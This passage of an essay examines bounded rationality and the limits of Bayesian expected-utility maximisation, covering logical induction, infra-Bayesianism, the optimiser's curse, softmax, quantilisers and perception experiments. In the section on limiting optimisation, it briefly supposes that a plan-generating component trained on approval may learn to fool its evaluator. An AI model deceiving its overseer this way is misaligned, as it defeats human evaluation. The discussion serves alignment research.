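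Garrabrant and colleagues propose a different standard, which treats the agent's probabilities as prices in a market that opens once a day. A share in a statement is worth 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. A *trader* is a rule for buying and selling shares given the prices, and it *exploits* the market if its possible losses stay limited while its possible gains grow without limit. The *logical induction criterion* is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. "Efficiently computable" usually means computable in time polynomial in the number of days so far, though *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) says this choice isn't crucial to the definition.

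Suppose the market keeps charging 0.15 for "the nth digit of π is a 7" as n increases. A trader who sells one share each day takes in 0.15 and pays out 1.00 about one day in ten, for an average gain of 0.05 a day. To satisfy the criterion, the market must bring the price down towards 0.10. Or suppose a program returns a single number for each input, and the market charges 0.60 for "it returns 0" and 0.60 for "it returns 1". A trader who sells both shares takes in 1.20 and pays out at most 1.00, which is a Dutch book against the market on every input, and the trader doesn't need to know what the program returns. The market's prices must come to reflect that the two answers exclude each other, even for inputs on which nobody has run the program.

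Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can meet this standard. Their algorithm gives each of a growing number of traders a limited budget, and each day it searches for prices at which their combined trades can make almost no profit. Such prices always exist because a trader's orders must change gradually as prices change.

This weakens the ban on Dutch books that supports ordinary probability theory. A full ban would protect the agent even from a bookmaker who knows every theorem, while the weaker one protects it only in the long run and only from strategies that are quick to compute. The agent's probabilities become consistent in the limit, but at any given time they may conflict, and a trader may profit for a long while before they adjust. Garrabrant and colleagues also admit that their algorithm wastes resources, has no way to choose which questions to work on and has poor bounds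 on how fast it learns. They call it theoretically interesting but impractical.

Logical uncertainty is a more serious problem for the standard account than a shortage of hypotheses. No finite agent can have exactly coherent probabilities for all of mathematics, so the behavioural reading is false for bets on arbitrary mathematical statements. It can still be true for bets whose connections are easy to see, such as those on the workshop's machine. A logical inductor fits part of the algorithmic reading because it computes probabilities, but it revises them by searching for new prices rather than by applying Bayes' rule.

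### Sets of probabilities

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's *infra-Bayesianism* responds to missing hypotheses by letting a hypothesis be incomplete. Instead of one probability distribution, a hypothesis is a set of them. The coin-watcher could suppose that each toss has some chance of heads between 0.3 and 0.7, without saying which, and this would be true of a fair coin. The agent then judges each policy π by the worst case in its set C:

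$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi\;\min_{\mu\in C}\;E_\mu^\pi[u]$$

Here E is the expected utility of following the policy if μ is the correct distribution. This agent would pay at most 0.30 for a ticket that is worth 1.00 if the coin lands heads, so it wouldn't lose money by trusting the wrong bias. It would also refuse the ticket at 0.40, even though the ticket is worth 0.50 on average if the coin is fair.

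Learning is harder with sets. Suppose a light on the workshop's machine perfectly indicates whether it is faulty, but the owner doesn't know whether "on" means faulty or sound. As before, a fifth of machines are faulty, a fault costs 100 and a replacement costs 30. If she ignores the light and runs every machine, she pays 20 on average, whatever "on" means. If she replaces a machine whenever the light is on, she pays 6 on average if "on" means faulty and 44 if it means sound. Running every machine therefore has the lowest worst-case average cost.

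Suppose the light comes on. If she applies Bayes' rule to each distribution separately, the machine is certainly faulty under one and certainly sound under the other. The worst case for running it is now 100, so she replaces it. She would have done the same if the light had stayed off. Looking at the light therefore makes her abandon her plan and pay 30 for every machine instead of 20.

Kosoy and Appel avoid this by also recording, for each distribution, how probable it made the observation and what the agent could expect in the cases that didn't happen. If "on" means faulty, the light had a probability of 0.2 of coming on, so running the machine adds 0.2 × 100 = 20 to her average cost, and the cases in which the light stays off add nothing. If "on" means sound, running the machine adds nothing now, but the cases in which the light stays off add 20. The worst-case average cost is therefore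 20 for running the machine and 44 for replacing it, so she keeps to her plan.

The drawback is that beliefs are no longer separate from goals, because the update depends on how bad the outcomes that didn't occur would have been. An ordinary Bayesian who considers the two wirings equally likely could make the same choices about the light as the owner. But that Bayesian would pay up to 0.50 for a ticket on either wiring, while the infra-Bayesian owner would pay nothing for either ticket alone. Across many decisions, any single prior may not fit all her choices.

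Infra-Bayesianism replaces the standard Bayesian account when an agent's hypotheses are incomplete. It uses sets of probability distributions, and the standard account is the special case in which each set has one member. It doesn't show that the standard account fails for an agent whose list of hypotheses is good enough, and it doesn't reduce the computation that inference requires.

### Models that are partly true

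Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objects in his essay *Why I'm not a Bayesian* (2024) that Bayesianism assigns degrees of belief to propositions that are either true or false. He thinks that people mostly reason with models, which vary in accuracy, and that the claims they make with these models have degrees of truth.

A claim can be only partly true even when nothing about it is uncertain, so a degree of truth is different from a probability. If the owner has measured two bearings and knows that each has used up 60 per cent of its normal life, she is certain of their condition, but "this bearing is worn" is still only partly true. If we gave the claim a probability of 0.6 for each bearing and treated the two as independent, "both are worn" would have a probability of 0.36. In a common version of fuzzy logic, the theory of partial truth, "both are worn" has a degree of truth of 0.6, the same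 as each claim alone. Newton's mechanics raises a similar difficulty, because a physicist gives it almost no chance of being exactly true, yet engineers rightly rely on it.

A Bayesian can answer by making the propositions precise. "This bearing will fail within 1,000 hours" is true or false, and so is "Newton's laws predict this load to within 1 per cent", which may have a probability of 0.999. This is often enough for decisions, since the owner needs to know the chance of failure, not whether the bearing counts as "worn". Another answer comes from the bounded-loss guarantee. If the weights in Bayes' rule measure trust in experts, an agent can give most of its weight to a model it knows to be false.

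Neither answer is complete. Someone has to choose the precise propositions, and the right ones depend on what the agent is doing, so part of the reasoning takes place before Bayes' rule applies. Each expert in the bounded-loss guarantee has to predict everything the agent will observe, so a model of bearings that makes no predictions about the weather can't be one. Logical induction and infra-Bayesianism allow such partial models. In logical induction, a trader can limit its bets to the patterns it knows, and in infra-Bayesianism, a set of distributions can leave the weather's probabilities unspecified.

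Ngo also argues that agents with fixed beliefs and goals, as theorists now describe them, can't learn new concepts. Wentworth and Lorell's programs could in principle build new submodels out of old ones, and an agent with a prior over all programs would already contain every concept that a computer can express. But that agent would be impossibly large, and nobody has shown how a small one should decide which concepts to build. Ngo's objection counts against the claim that Bayes' rule describes all of an agent's reasoning, including how it arrives at the hypotheses it compares. It doesn't affect the behavioural reading wherever the outcomes are precise.

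## Limits on choosing the action with the highest expected utility

An agent that has settled on its hypotheses and outcomes still has to compare its options, and a finite agent usually has only an estimate of each option's expected utility. Suppose an agent compares ten options that are all worth 0. The errors in its estimates are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the ten is 1.54 on average, so an agent that picks the option with the highest estimate overestimates its value by an average of 1.54.

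### The optimiser's curse

Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) and proved that it can arise with any unbiased estimates. The agent estimates that the best-looking option, L, is worth at least as much as the truly best option, T, but L is actually worth no more than T. The agent therefore overestimates L by at least as much as it overestimates T. Because the estimates are unbiased, its error about T averages zero, so its overestimate of L averages zero or more.

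The average disappointment grows with the number of options, from 0.85 for three to about 2 for thirty. It shrinks when the options' true values differ. If three options are spaced one standard deviation apart, the agent picks the best one 73 per cent of the time and overestimates the value of its choice by 0.54 on average. The original paper gave 0.22, which Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007. Errors shared by all the options also do less harm, because they raise or lower every estimate together.

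The optimizer’s curse can lead to bad decisions when some estimates are less reliable than others. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer’s curse*, stresses that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate and not a bad decision, which is right when all the estimates are equally reliable, because the highest one is still the best bet. A commenter on *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins, each marked with an estimate of how many it holds. One box was marked 50, which was exact. The numbers on the other nine were off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, and the highest of them was 60. All nine held 45 coins, so anyone who chose the box marked 60 got five fewer coins than the box marked 50 held. In the simulations in *Visual demonstration of Optimizer’s curse*, where some regions are noisier than others, an agent that examines more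 options eventually does worse than one that picks at random.

### When a Bayesian expects no disappointment

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence and combine it with a prior. If the true values have mean m and variance τ², and the errors have variance σ², the posterior mean for an option with estimate v̂ is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,\hat v+\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,m$$

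This *shrinks* the estimate towards m, and less reliable estimates shrink more. Suppose the true values of ten options vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors in the estimates also have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is then 2.18 on average. The Bayesian halves it and expects 1.09, which is also what she gets on average. When the estimates are equally reliable, shrinking them lowers what she expects but doesn't change which option she chooses. When their reliability differs, her choice can change. An estimate of 2 with an error variance of 4 shrinks to 0.4, while an estimate of 1 with an error variance of 0.25 shrinks to 0.8, so she chooses the second option instead of the first.

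A Bayesian agent doesn't need to correct further for having picked the highest estimate, because her posterior already takes all the estimates into account. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) describes an exception from product testing. If a company tests a single change many times and estimates its effect only from the tests that came out well, even a Bayesian estimate needs correcting.

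The remedy depends on the prior. In the opening example, where all ten options are worth 0, a Bayesian who assumes their values have a standard deviation of 1 expects 0.77 from her choice and still gets 0. She could notice her mistake because the estimates have a variance of about 1, while her assumptions imply about 2. Mudd and colleagues use past experiments in a similar way to estimate how much the true effects vary.

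Experience helps least with extreme options, which argmax tends to select. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a model that fits past data accurately but recommends a treatment from a range where data are sparse. The treatment achieves nothing, yet its predicted benefit can be arbitrarily large. Demski and Garrabrant had written that Bayesian estimates eliminate predictable disappointment, but warned that this requires realisability, meaning that the truth is among the agent's hypotheses. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), Demski withdrew even this qualified claim. He argues that an agent needs *calibration*, which means that nobody could improve its estimates by systematically raising or lowering them. Bayesian updating doesn't guarantee calibration without realisability, and no amount of ordinary experience calibrates an agent for values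 it has rarely encountered.

A broad prior offers only partial protection. If an agent is unsure which of several things is valuable and maximises the average across those hypotheses, it may give up everything valued under one hypothesis for gains under the others. Demski notes that, in the worst case, only a hypothesis with more than half the weight is safe from being sacrificed in this way. One reader replied that the danger is smaller if a little extra of one thing falls far short of making up for the loss of something important.

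A defender of argmax can answer that all these failures come from faulty beliefs. *AISC team report*, on agents that optimise less than fully, agrees that maximising would be the best policy for an agent whose beliefs captured all the available information. This is a sound defence of expected utility as an ideal, but an agent that can't have such beliefs may do better with a rule that relies less on its highest estimates than argmax does.

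### Stopping at good enough

Estimates also take time and effort. The economist Herbert Simon proposed that people *satisfice*, meaning they take the first option that meets some minimum standard. Suppose the workshop's owner is looking for a used machine. Each machine is worth between 0 and 100 to her, with all values equally likely, and inspecting one costs 2. If she takes the first machine worth at least 80, on average she inspects five, pays 10 and gets a machine worth 90, for a net gain of 80. If she inspects ten and takes the best, she gets a machine worth 90.9 on average but pays 20, for a net gain of 70.9.

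No other standard does better than 80. Once the owner has found a machine worth 80, another inspection has a one-in-five chance of finding a better one, worth 10 more on average. The expected gain is therefore 2, exactly the cost of looking. An expected-utility maximiser who counts the cost of search would satisfice in this case, so satisficing here is no evidence against the behavioural reading. But the owner could arrive at 80 without calculating anything, by raising her standard when good machines turn up quickly and lowering it when they don't.

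Other forms of satisficing don't use probabilities. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, asks where the Bayesian remedy would get its distributions, and suggests choosing the option that could tolerate the largest error and still meet a requirement. Suppose one machine has an estimated value of 60, give or take 10, and another 80, give or take 40. If the owner needs a value of at least 50, the first estimate could be off by its full margin and the second by only 0.75 of its margin, so she takes the first machine. If she needs 70, only the second machine's estimate is high enough, so she takes that one. Ben-Haim's rule still maximises a score, but the score is tolerance for error rather than expected utility.

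### Softmax and the price of precision

In *A Unified Framework for Resource-Bounded Autonomous Agents Interacting with Unknown Environments*, Ortega (2010) notes that rational choice seems to require enormous computation, while spiders and ants manage complex tasks with very little. He and Daniel Braun developed a theory of bounded rationality that includes classical expected-utility maximisation as a limiting case.

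In their approach, an agent starts with default probabilities p₀(a) for its actions, which might reflect habit. Deliberation moves it to new probabilities p(a), and the further it moves, the more it pays. It maximises average utility minus an information cost:

$$F(p)=\sum_a p(a)\,U(a)-\frac1\beta\sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{p_0(a)}$$

The second sum is the *relative entropy* of p with respect to p₀. It is 0 when the two are the same and positive otherwise. The number β says how cheap deliberation is. To find the best p, define

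$$p^*(a)=\frac{p_0(a)\,e^{\beta U(a)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_a p_0(a)\,e^{\beta U(a)}$$

Taking logarithms gives βU(a) = ln(p*(a)/p₀(a)) + ln Z. If we substitute this for the utilities in the first equation, the default probabilities cancel:

$$F(p)=\frac1\beta\ln Z-\frac1\beta\sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{p^*(a)}$$

Only the last sum depends on p. It is another relative entropy, so F is highest when the sum is 0, which happens only when p = p*. The best policy is therefore the *softmax* rule, which makes p(a) proportional to p₀(a)exp(βU(a)). When β is 0 the agent keeps its defaults, and as β grows the rule approaches argmax.

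With two actions worth 1 and 0, equal defaults and β = 2, the agent chooses the better action 88 per cent of the time:

| Policy | Average utility | Information cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep the defaults | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| softmax | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| argmax | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

Softmax replaces argmax for choosing actions, but we derived it by finding the policy with the highest net value, which is itself an argmax over policies. If the agent had to calculate this policy, the calculation would use resources too, and so would deciding how much to calculate. But the agent can follow the softmax rule without calculating the policy. For example, it could draw an action from its defaults, accept it if it is worth 1, accept it with probability e⁻², or 0.135, if it is worth 0, and otherwise draw again. This procedure chooses the better action 88 per cent of the time, takes fewer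 than two draws on average and never compares two actions. The algorithmic reading is therefore false of this agent, even though it acts as if it maximised net value.

If we may choose the defaults freely, softmax fits any set of choice probabilities above zero, so the behavioural claim is weaker than it looks. Softmax makes a testable prediction only if the defaults and β stay fixed across tasks. In the example, the odds in favour of the better action are e², or about 7.4 to 1. With both fixed, doubling the difference in utility should square these odds to about 55 to 1, so the agent should choose the better action 98 per cent of the time.

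Using relative entropy to measure the cost of deliberation is also an assumption. Gottwald and Braun (2019), in *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty*, treat deliberation as a process that uses resources to eliminate options, and show that many other cost functions are possible. Picking one of 1,024 equally likely options takes ten bits of information, which matches the ten comparisons needed to search a sorted list when each comparison halves the options. An agent that has to check an unsorted list one item at a time may need a thousand steps, so relative entropy would badly understate the resources it uses.

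### Limiting how hard an agent optimises

Softmax doesn't protect an agent from a very large error. If 10,000 plans have scores near 0 and one of them has a mistaken score of 20, an agent with equal defaults and β = 1 chooses that plan almost every time. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantiliser* for such cases. It needs a distribution P over actions that we have some reason to trust, such as the ones people normally take. It ranks the actions by estimated utility, keeps the top fraction f of P and picks from these at random, in proportion to P.

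The quantiliser never makes any action more than 1/f times as likely as P does. If C(a) is a hidden cost that is never negative and has an average of c under P, and q(a) is the quantiliser's probability of taking action a, then

$$\sum_a q(a)\,C(a)\;\le\;\frac1f\sum_a P(a)\,C(a)=\frac cf$$

Suppose one of the 10,000 plans would cause damage of 1,000, the others are harmless, and P gives each plan the same probability. Then c is 0.1. A quantiliser with f = 0.01 picks at random from the hundred best-looking plans, so even if the harmful plan is among them, the expected damage is 10. If the harmful plan looks best, argmax chooses it and the damage is 1,000.

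A commenter on *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* objected that mild optimisation reduces the bias behind the optimiser's curse but doesn't remove it. This is true of quantilisers, but the reduction matters. Suppose the options are all worth 0 and the errors are the same as before. The best-looking of a million options then appears to be worth 4.9, and this figure grows with the number of options. The top 1 per cent appear to be worth 2.7 on average, however many options there are.

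Demski and Garrabrant raise harder problems. Nobody has said where the trusted distribution comes from or how to estimate c. Lowering f seems to improve performance but increases the risk, possibly until the agent suddenly fails. A quantiliser also has no particular reason to make its successors quantilisers.

A quantiliser is also the result of an argmax, taken over policies instead of actions. Suppose a designer knows only that hidden costs average c under P, and wants to keep the expected cost within c/f whichever actions carry those costs. She can't make any action more than 1/f times as likely as it is under P, because that action might carry the whole cost. Within this limit, she gets the highest average score by giving the top-ranked actions as much probability as the limit allows, which is what a quantiliser does.

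Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues that an agent needn't search for the plan that its own evaluator rates highest. If the workshop's owner judges plans by picturing their results, the conceivable plan that she would rate highest is probably one that fools her, such as a sales pitch so persuasive that she overlooks its faults. She has no reason to look for it, because she wants working machines rather than plans that she rates highly. She thinks of a few ways to get them, checks these for problems and picks one.

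This is a good description of how people plan, and it counts against the version of the algorithmic reading in which an agent runs argmax over everything it could do. It counts less against expected-utility maximisation, because an owner who knows that her judgement is fallible, and that a wider search is more likely to turn up plans she misjudges, may maximise expected utility by searching less. Defenders of argmax can reply that hard problems need large searches, so an agent that considers only a few plans may never find one that works. And if training rewards the part of the agent that suggests plans whenever its plans are approved, that part may learn to fool the evaluator, even though the agent as a whole never set out to. Turner's argument therefore works best for agents whose goals already shape which plans occur to them.

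### An agent that reasons about its own choice

Whatever rule an agent uses to choose, it has to know what each action would lead to. This is hard for an agent that can predict its own actions. In the *five-and-ten problem*, which Demski and Garrabrant describe, an agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note and wants as much money as possible. The agent is a program that knows its own code and its environment's code. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y". If it finds such a proof with x greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10.

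Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the 5, it gets 5, and if it takes the 10, it gets 0". The agent goes wrong as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof of P. Given enough time, the agent finds it, and because 5 is greater than 0, it takes the 5.
2. The first half of P is then true, because the agent takes the 5 and gets 5.
3. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the 10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is true.
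4. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent can prove this much by examining its own code.
5. *Löb's theorem* says that if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P.

In symbols, with □ for "it is provable that", the theorem is

$$\Box(\Box P\to P)\to\Box P$$

P is therefore provable, and the agent finds the proof and takes the 5. The agent rejects the 10 because of a belief about it that is true only because the agent rejects it, and thinking for longer doesn't help.

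The agent's choice depends on the details of the program. An agent that looks for the shortest proof about both actions takes the 10, because there is a short proof that each note is worth its face value. But if we make the environment harder to predict without changing the payoffs, the misleading proof may be shorter.

A similar problem arises with probabilities. An agent that is certain it won't take the 10 can't calculate its expected utility given that it does, because the formula divides by the probability of taking the 10, which is zero. A little uncertainty makes the calculation possible but doesn't guarantee a sensible result. If an agent believes that it would turn right only after a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, it will expect turning right to go badly, and for that reason alone it will always turn left.

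One remedy is *epsilon-exploration*, in which the agent occasionally takes each action at times it can't predict and learns from what happens. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the results can still mislead the agent. Suppose an interviewer who can read an applicant's character is hiring a security guard. The interviewer may overlook a rare, random theft but would never hire someone who stole as a matter of policy. An applicant who experimented with rare, random thefts would therefore wrongly learn that stealing pays.

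The workshop's calculator avoids all this because its programmer left the action as a blank in its model. It works out the cost of "replace" and the cost of "run" without having to predict which it will choose. Leaving the action blank also solves the five-and-ten problem, where the agent's choice enters the environment in only one place. The right approach is less clear when the environment contains a copy of the agent or someone who can predict it, because we must then decide whether to fill in the copy's action or the prediction as well. The five-and-ten problem therefore doesn't refute the algorithmic reading but shows that it is incomplete, because someone has to define the expected utility of an action the agent won't take before anything can compute it.

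### When randomising beats argmax

If an agent's choice affects the world only through the action it takes, randomising can't help, because the expected utility of a random choice is an average:

$$\sum_a p(a)\,U(a)\;\le\;\max_a U(a)$$

In the two-action example, softmax gets 0.88 and argmax gets 1 before we subtract any penalty for deliberation. Randomising may help when something else, such as an opponent's move, depends on how the agent chooses. A guard who can watch only one of two doors will never catch a thief who can predict which door he will watch, but if the guard chooses by tossing a coin, he will catch the thief half the time. Randomising can also help an agent that judges its policies by the worst case over a set of distributions.

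It can even help when there is no opponent, as the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1997 with the *absent-minded driver*. A driver passes two identical exits on his way home and can't remember whether he has already passed one. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. If he always leaves he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. If he continues with probability q at each exit, he gets on average

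$$4q(1-q)+q^2=4q-3q^2$$

The expected payoff is highest at q = 2/3, where it is 4/3. The averaging argument fails here because the driver randomises separately at each exit. If he instead tossed a coin once before setting off to decide whether always to leave or always to continue, his expected payoff would be at most 1.

The driver's policy of continuing two-thirds of the time maximises expected utility over policies, but he can't find it by comparing actions at an exit. If he expects always to continue, he is equally likely to be at either exit. Leaving is then worth 2 on average and continuing is worth 1, so he should leave. If he expects always to leave, he must be at the first exit, and continuing is worth 4, so he should continue. If he expects to continue two-thirds of the time, the chance that he is at the first exit is three-fifths, and both actions are worth 1.6, so choosing the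 action with the highest expected utility permits either action or any mix of the two.

One bit of memory would let him leave at the second exit every time and get 4, so randomising makes up for some of what he has forgotten. Small agents also have to merge many histories into the same internal state, so a table that stores one action for each state may do worse than one that stores a probability.

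Comparing actions can also go wrong for an agent with a perfect memory. In a game that Demski and Garrabrant describe, Alice draws a high or a low card with equal probability and may show it to Bob. Bob then honestly states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. When she holds a low card, showing it reduces her loss from 25 cents to nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will infer that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever it is. That policy costs her 50 cents on average, compared with 25 cents for never showing her card. Under *updateless decision theory*, she follows the policy that looked best before she saw the card. The theory still uses argmax, but applies it to policies, and it works only if Alice can foresee every situation she might face.

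### Geometric rationality

In these cases a random policy is useful for what it achieves. Garrabrant's work on *geometric rationality* allows an agent to prefer a lottery for its own sake. It therefore rejects the independence axiom, under which an agent's preference between two options doesn't change when the same lottery is mixed into both. Garrabrant replaces some of the ordinary averages in decision theory with geometric ones, which multiply numbers instead of adding them.

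An agent that maximises the geometric average of its outcomes still satisfies the axiom. Suppose a gambler can bet any part of her money at even odds on a coin that she wins with probability 0.6. To maximise her average wealth she should bet everything each time, but after ten bets she would have a 99.4 per cent chance of being ruined. To maximise the geometric average she should bet a fifth of her money each time. This is the same as maximising the expected logarithm of her wealth, so she is still an expected-utility maximiser.

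The conflict comes from combining both kinds of average. Suppose a workshop has two owners, Ann and Ben, and its decisions maximise the geometric average of their expected utilities. A press is worth 1 to Ann and 0.1 to Ben, and a lathe is worth 0 to Ann and 1 to Ben.

| Decision | Ann | Ben | Geometric average |
|---|---|---|---|
| press | 1 | 0.1 | 0.32 |
| lathe | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

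The workshop prefers the press to the lathe. The independence axiom implies that it should then prefer the press to a coin toss between the two. But it prefers the coin toss, because the toss gives each owner a fair chance.

A defender of independence can point out that if the toss selects the lathe, the workshop faces an outcome it values at 0 and would pay for another toss. An opponent could keep charging for new tosses until one selected the press. The workshop avoids this if it sticks to its original plan, as Alice does. It could also count "the lathe, after a fair toss" as a different outcome from "the lathe". Its preferences would then fit expected utility again, but the theory would be easier to satisfy, as it was when utility could attach to whole histories.

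Geometric averages also require more information than the standard account provides. Adding a constant to an ordinary utility function changes no choices. But if we add 1 to all of Ben's utilities, the geometric averages become 1.05 for the press and 0.88 for the coin toss, and the workshop buys the press. Someone therefore has to decide what counts as zero for each owner, which can't be inferred from choices between lotteries. This may be worth doing for a group that has to share out benefits, but for a single agent it depends on whether the agent has parts that can be treated unfairly.

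## Behavioural experiments on people and language models

Psychologists can test the two halves of the standard account separately. They can control the evidence to check whether people's beliefs follow Bayes' rule, and control the options to check whether their choices fit a utility function. The account fits behaviour best in perception and movement, where people have a lifetime of practice and don't have to state probabilities.

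### Weighing sight against touch

When someone looks at an object while holding it, sight and touch each give a slightly wrong estimate of its size. Suppose the errors are independent and normally distributed, with variance σ²_V for vision and σ²_T for touch, and every size is equally likely beforehand. The best estimate is then a weighted average of the two, and the weight on vision is

$$w_V=\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_T^2}$$

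In one test of this rule, four people judged which of two raised bars, each about 55 mm high, was taller. The experimenters first measured how finely each person could judge height by touch alone and by sight alone. People could reliably detect a difference of about 8.5 per cent by touch and 4 per cent by sight when the image was clear, but they needed a difference of 20 per cent when the experimenters added a lot of visual noise. These thresholds are proportional to the standard deviations of the errors, so the weight on vision should be 0.82 for the clear image and 0.15 for the noisiest one.

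The four participants then used both senses at once, while the experimenters made the seen and felt heights differ by up to 6 mm. None of them noticed the difference. The heights they reported showed how much weight they gave each sense, and these weights were close to the predictions. The amount of noise changed at random from trial to trial, so participants must have adjusted the weights within the one second they saw and felt each bar.

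This is strong evidence for the behavioural reading on this task, because the experimenters measured the variances beforehand and had nothing left to adjust. But the formula treats all heights as equally likely, so the experiment doesn't test whether people use a prior. It also doesn't show that people calculate variances, because the experimenters proposed a mechanism that gives roughly the right weights without calculating any weight or variance explicitly. In this mechanism, each sense has a population of nerve cells that each respond most strongly to one height, and noise spreads the activity over more cells. Multiplying the two patterns of activity, cell by cell, gives a peak nearer to the narrower pattern.

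### Learning a prior by pointing

Körding and Wolpert, in *Bayesian integration in sensorimotor learning* (2004), tested whether people can learn a prior. Ten people each moved a hidden finger towards a target 2,000 times. A cursor represented the finger, but a computer shifted it to the right by a new random amount on each trial, with a mean of 1 cm and a standard deviation of 0.5 cm. Halfway through the movement, the cursor either appeared for a tenth of a second, as a clear dot, a small cloud of dots or a large cloud, or stayed hidden.

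A Bayesian would move her estimate of the shift from what she saw towards the average of 1 cm, as in Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimiser's curse, and would move it further when the cursor was blurrier. People behaved this way. When they couldn't see the cursor, they pointed 0.97 cm to the left of the target, which almost exactly cancels the average shift. When the shift was 2 cm, they left uncorrected about a third of the centimetre above the average after seeing a clear dot, and more than two-thirds after seeing a large cloud.

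Körding and Wolpert compared this explanation with simple trial and error. People saw where the cursor ended up only on trials with the clear dot, so someone who had learned a correction from those trials would have applied the same correction to the clouds. In a second experiment, the shifts clustered around two values, and six new people again responded roughly as a Bayesian would. But they saw where the cursor ended up on every trial, so trial and error could explain that result.

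The match is less impressive than the one for sight and touch, because Körding and Wolpert inferred each person's visual error from the same responses the model was meant to explain. They accept that the match is only qualitative. When other researchers repeated the experiment with seven people, corrections again depended on blur, but people treated the small cloud much like the clear dot.

Duffy, Igan and colleagues (2021), in *On Bayesian integration in sensorimotor learning*, reanalysed the original data trial by trial and rejected the Bayesian explanation. They warn that averages can mislead. Someone who always copied the last shift he saw would point to the right place on average without having learned the distribution. They found that, when people saw no cursor, the distance they pointed to the left was roughly

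$$0.69+0.29\times(\text{last shift seen})$$

They call this a recency bias, and the evidence for it is good. But someone who only copied the last shift would have 0 and 1 in this equation. The actual figures correspond to giving 71 per cent of the weight to a fixed value of 0.97 cm, very close to the true average, and 29 per cent to the last shift. Duffy and colleagues found no effect of the running average of past shifts, but that average hardly changes after a thousand trials, so their analysis had little chance of detecting one.

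Duffy and colleagues also argue that people relied more on the clouds than on the clear dot. Their main measure is how far the cursor's apparent final position changed for each centimetre its halfway position changed. This was 0.32 cm for the dot and 0.48 cm for the large cloud. But someone who fully corrected for what she saw would score 0, so the higher score for the cloud could mean that people relied on it less. Duffy and colleagues report that other measures gave the same result. The journal version, *On Bayesian integration in sensorimotor learning* (Duffy, Hertel and colleagues, 2022), claims only that people were not more sensitive to the smaller display.

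The best evidence in these results against people being ideal Bayesians is the variability of their final positions. An ideal Bayesian who couldn't see the cursor would aim at the same point every time. People's final positions varied slightly more on trials where they couldn't see the cursor than on the others, with a standard deviation of 0.66 cm compared with 0.60 cm. Noise in their movements might account for some of this variability.

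### Where people fall short

People do worse when they have to report probabilities. *The Bayesian brain* describes a task with two urns that contain different mixtures of green and yellow marbles. The experimenter picks an urn with a known probability and draws a marble, and people say how likely it is to have come from urn A. We can fit their answers with

$$\log\frac{P(A\mid\text{marble})}{P(B\mid\text{marble})}=\alpha\log\frac{P(\text{marble}\mid A)}{P(\text{marble}\mid B)}+\beta\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

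Under Bayes' rule, α (the weight on new evidence) and β (the weight on the prior) are both 1. Across many experiments both are below 1, though β is close to it, so people change their minds in the right direction but not far enough. An agent penalised for updating would behave in much the same way, because its α would be 1/(1+λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty, and its β would be 1.

No single correction of this kind works for every task. *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference* notes that people ignore how common each occupation is when they guess a stranger's occupation from a description. In that task β is close to 0. People also judge the smaller of two equally heavy objects to be heavier. Larger objects usually weigh more, so a simple prior would produce the opposite error.

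*Suboptimality in perceptual decision making* (2018) reviews eight kinds of failure in perception, including badly placed decision thresholds, poor trade-offs between speed and accuracy, and inappropriate confidence. Rahnev and Denison want researchers to test explanations for these failures instead of debating whether perception is optimal. This is sensible, because poor performance can have very different causes. *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* distinguishes people who follow the wrong rule from people who follow the right rule imprecisely. The algorithmic reading could still be true of the second group. According to the paper, earlier reports of suboptimal behaviour, such as giving one sense too much weight, couldn't be used to tell the two groups apart.

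Experiments with more than two alternatives bear directly on the informational reading, because an agent can record a posterior over two alternatives with a single number but needs three numbers for four. In *The suboptimality of perceptual decision making with multiple alternatives*, Yeon and Rahnev (2020) ran four such experiments and modelled what information people used to decide. They concluded that most sensory information is lost before it reaches the decision. If so, the state from which people decide doesn't carry the full posterior, even if an earlier stage of perception does.

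### One answer and three Bayesian explanations

Neither a good match nor a bad one settles whether someone is Bayesian, because the theorist can usually choose the prior, the likelihood and the utilities. Suppose the workshop's owner hears a beep and says that the probability of a fault is 0.5, when the correct answer is 0.69. Each of these assumptions makes her answer optimal:

| Assumption | Why she answers 0.5 |
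|---|---|
| She thinks only a tenth of machines are faulty. | The prior odds of 1 to 9 and a likelihood ratio of 9 give even odds. |
| She thinks the test is right only 80 per cent of the time. | The prior odds of 1 to 4 and a likelihood ratio of 4 give even odds. |
| She believes 0.69 but minds errors 2.25 times as much when the machine is sound. | If the penalty is the squared error, reporting 0.5 has the lowest expected penalty. |

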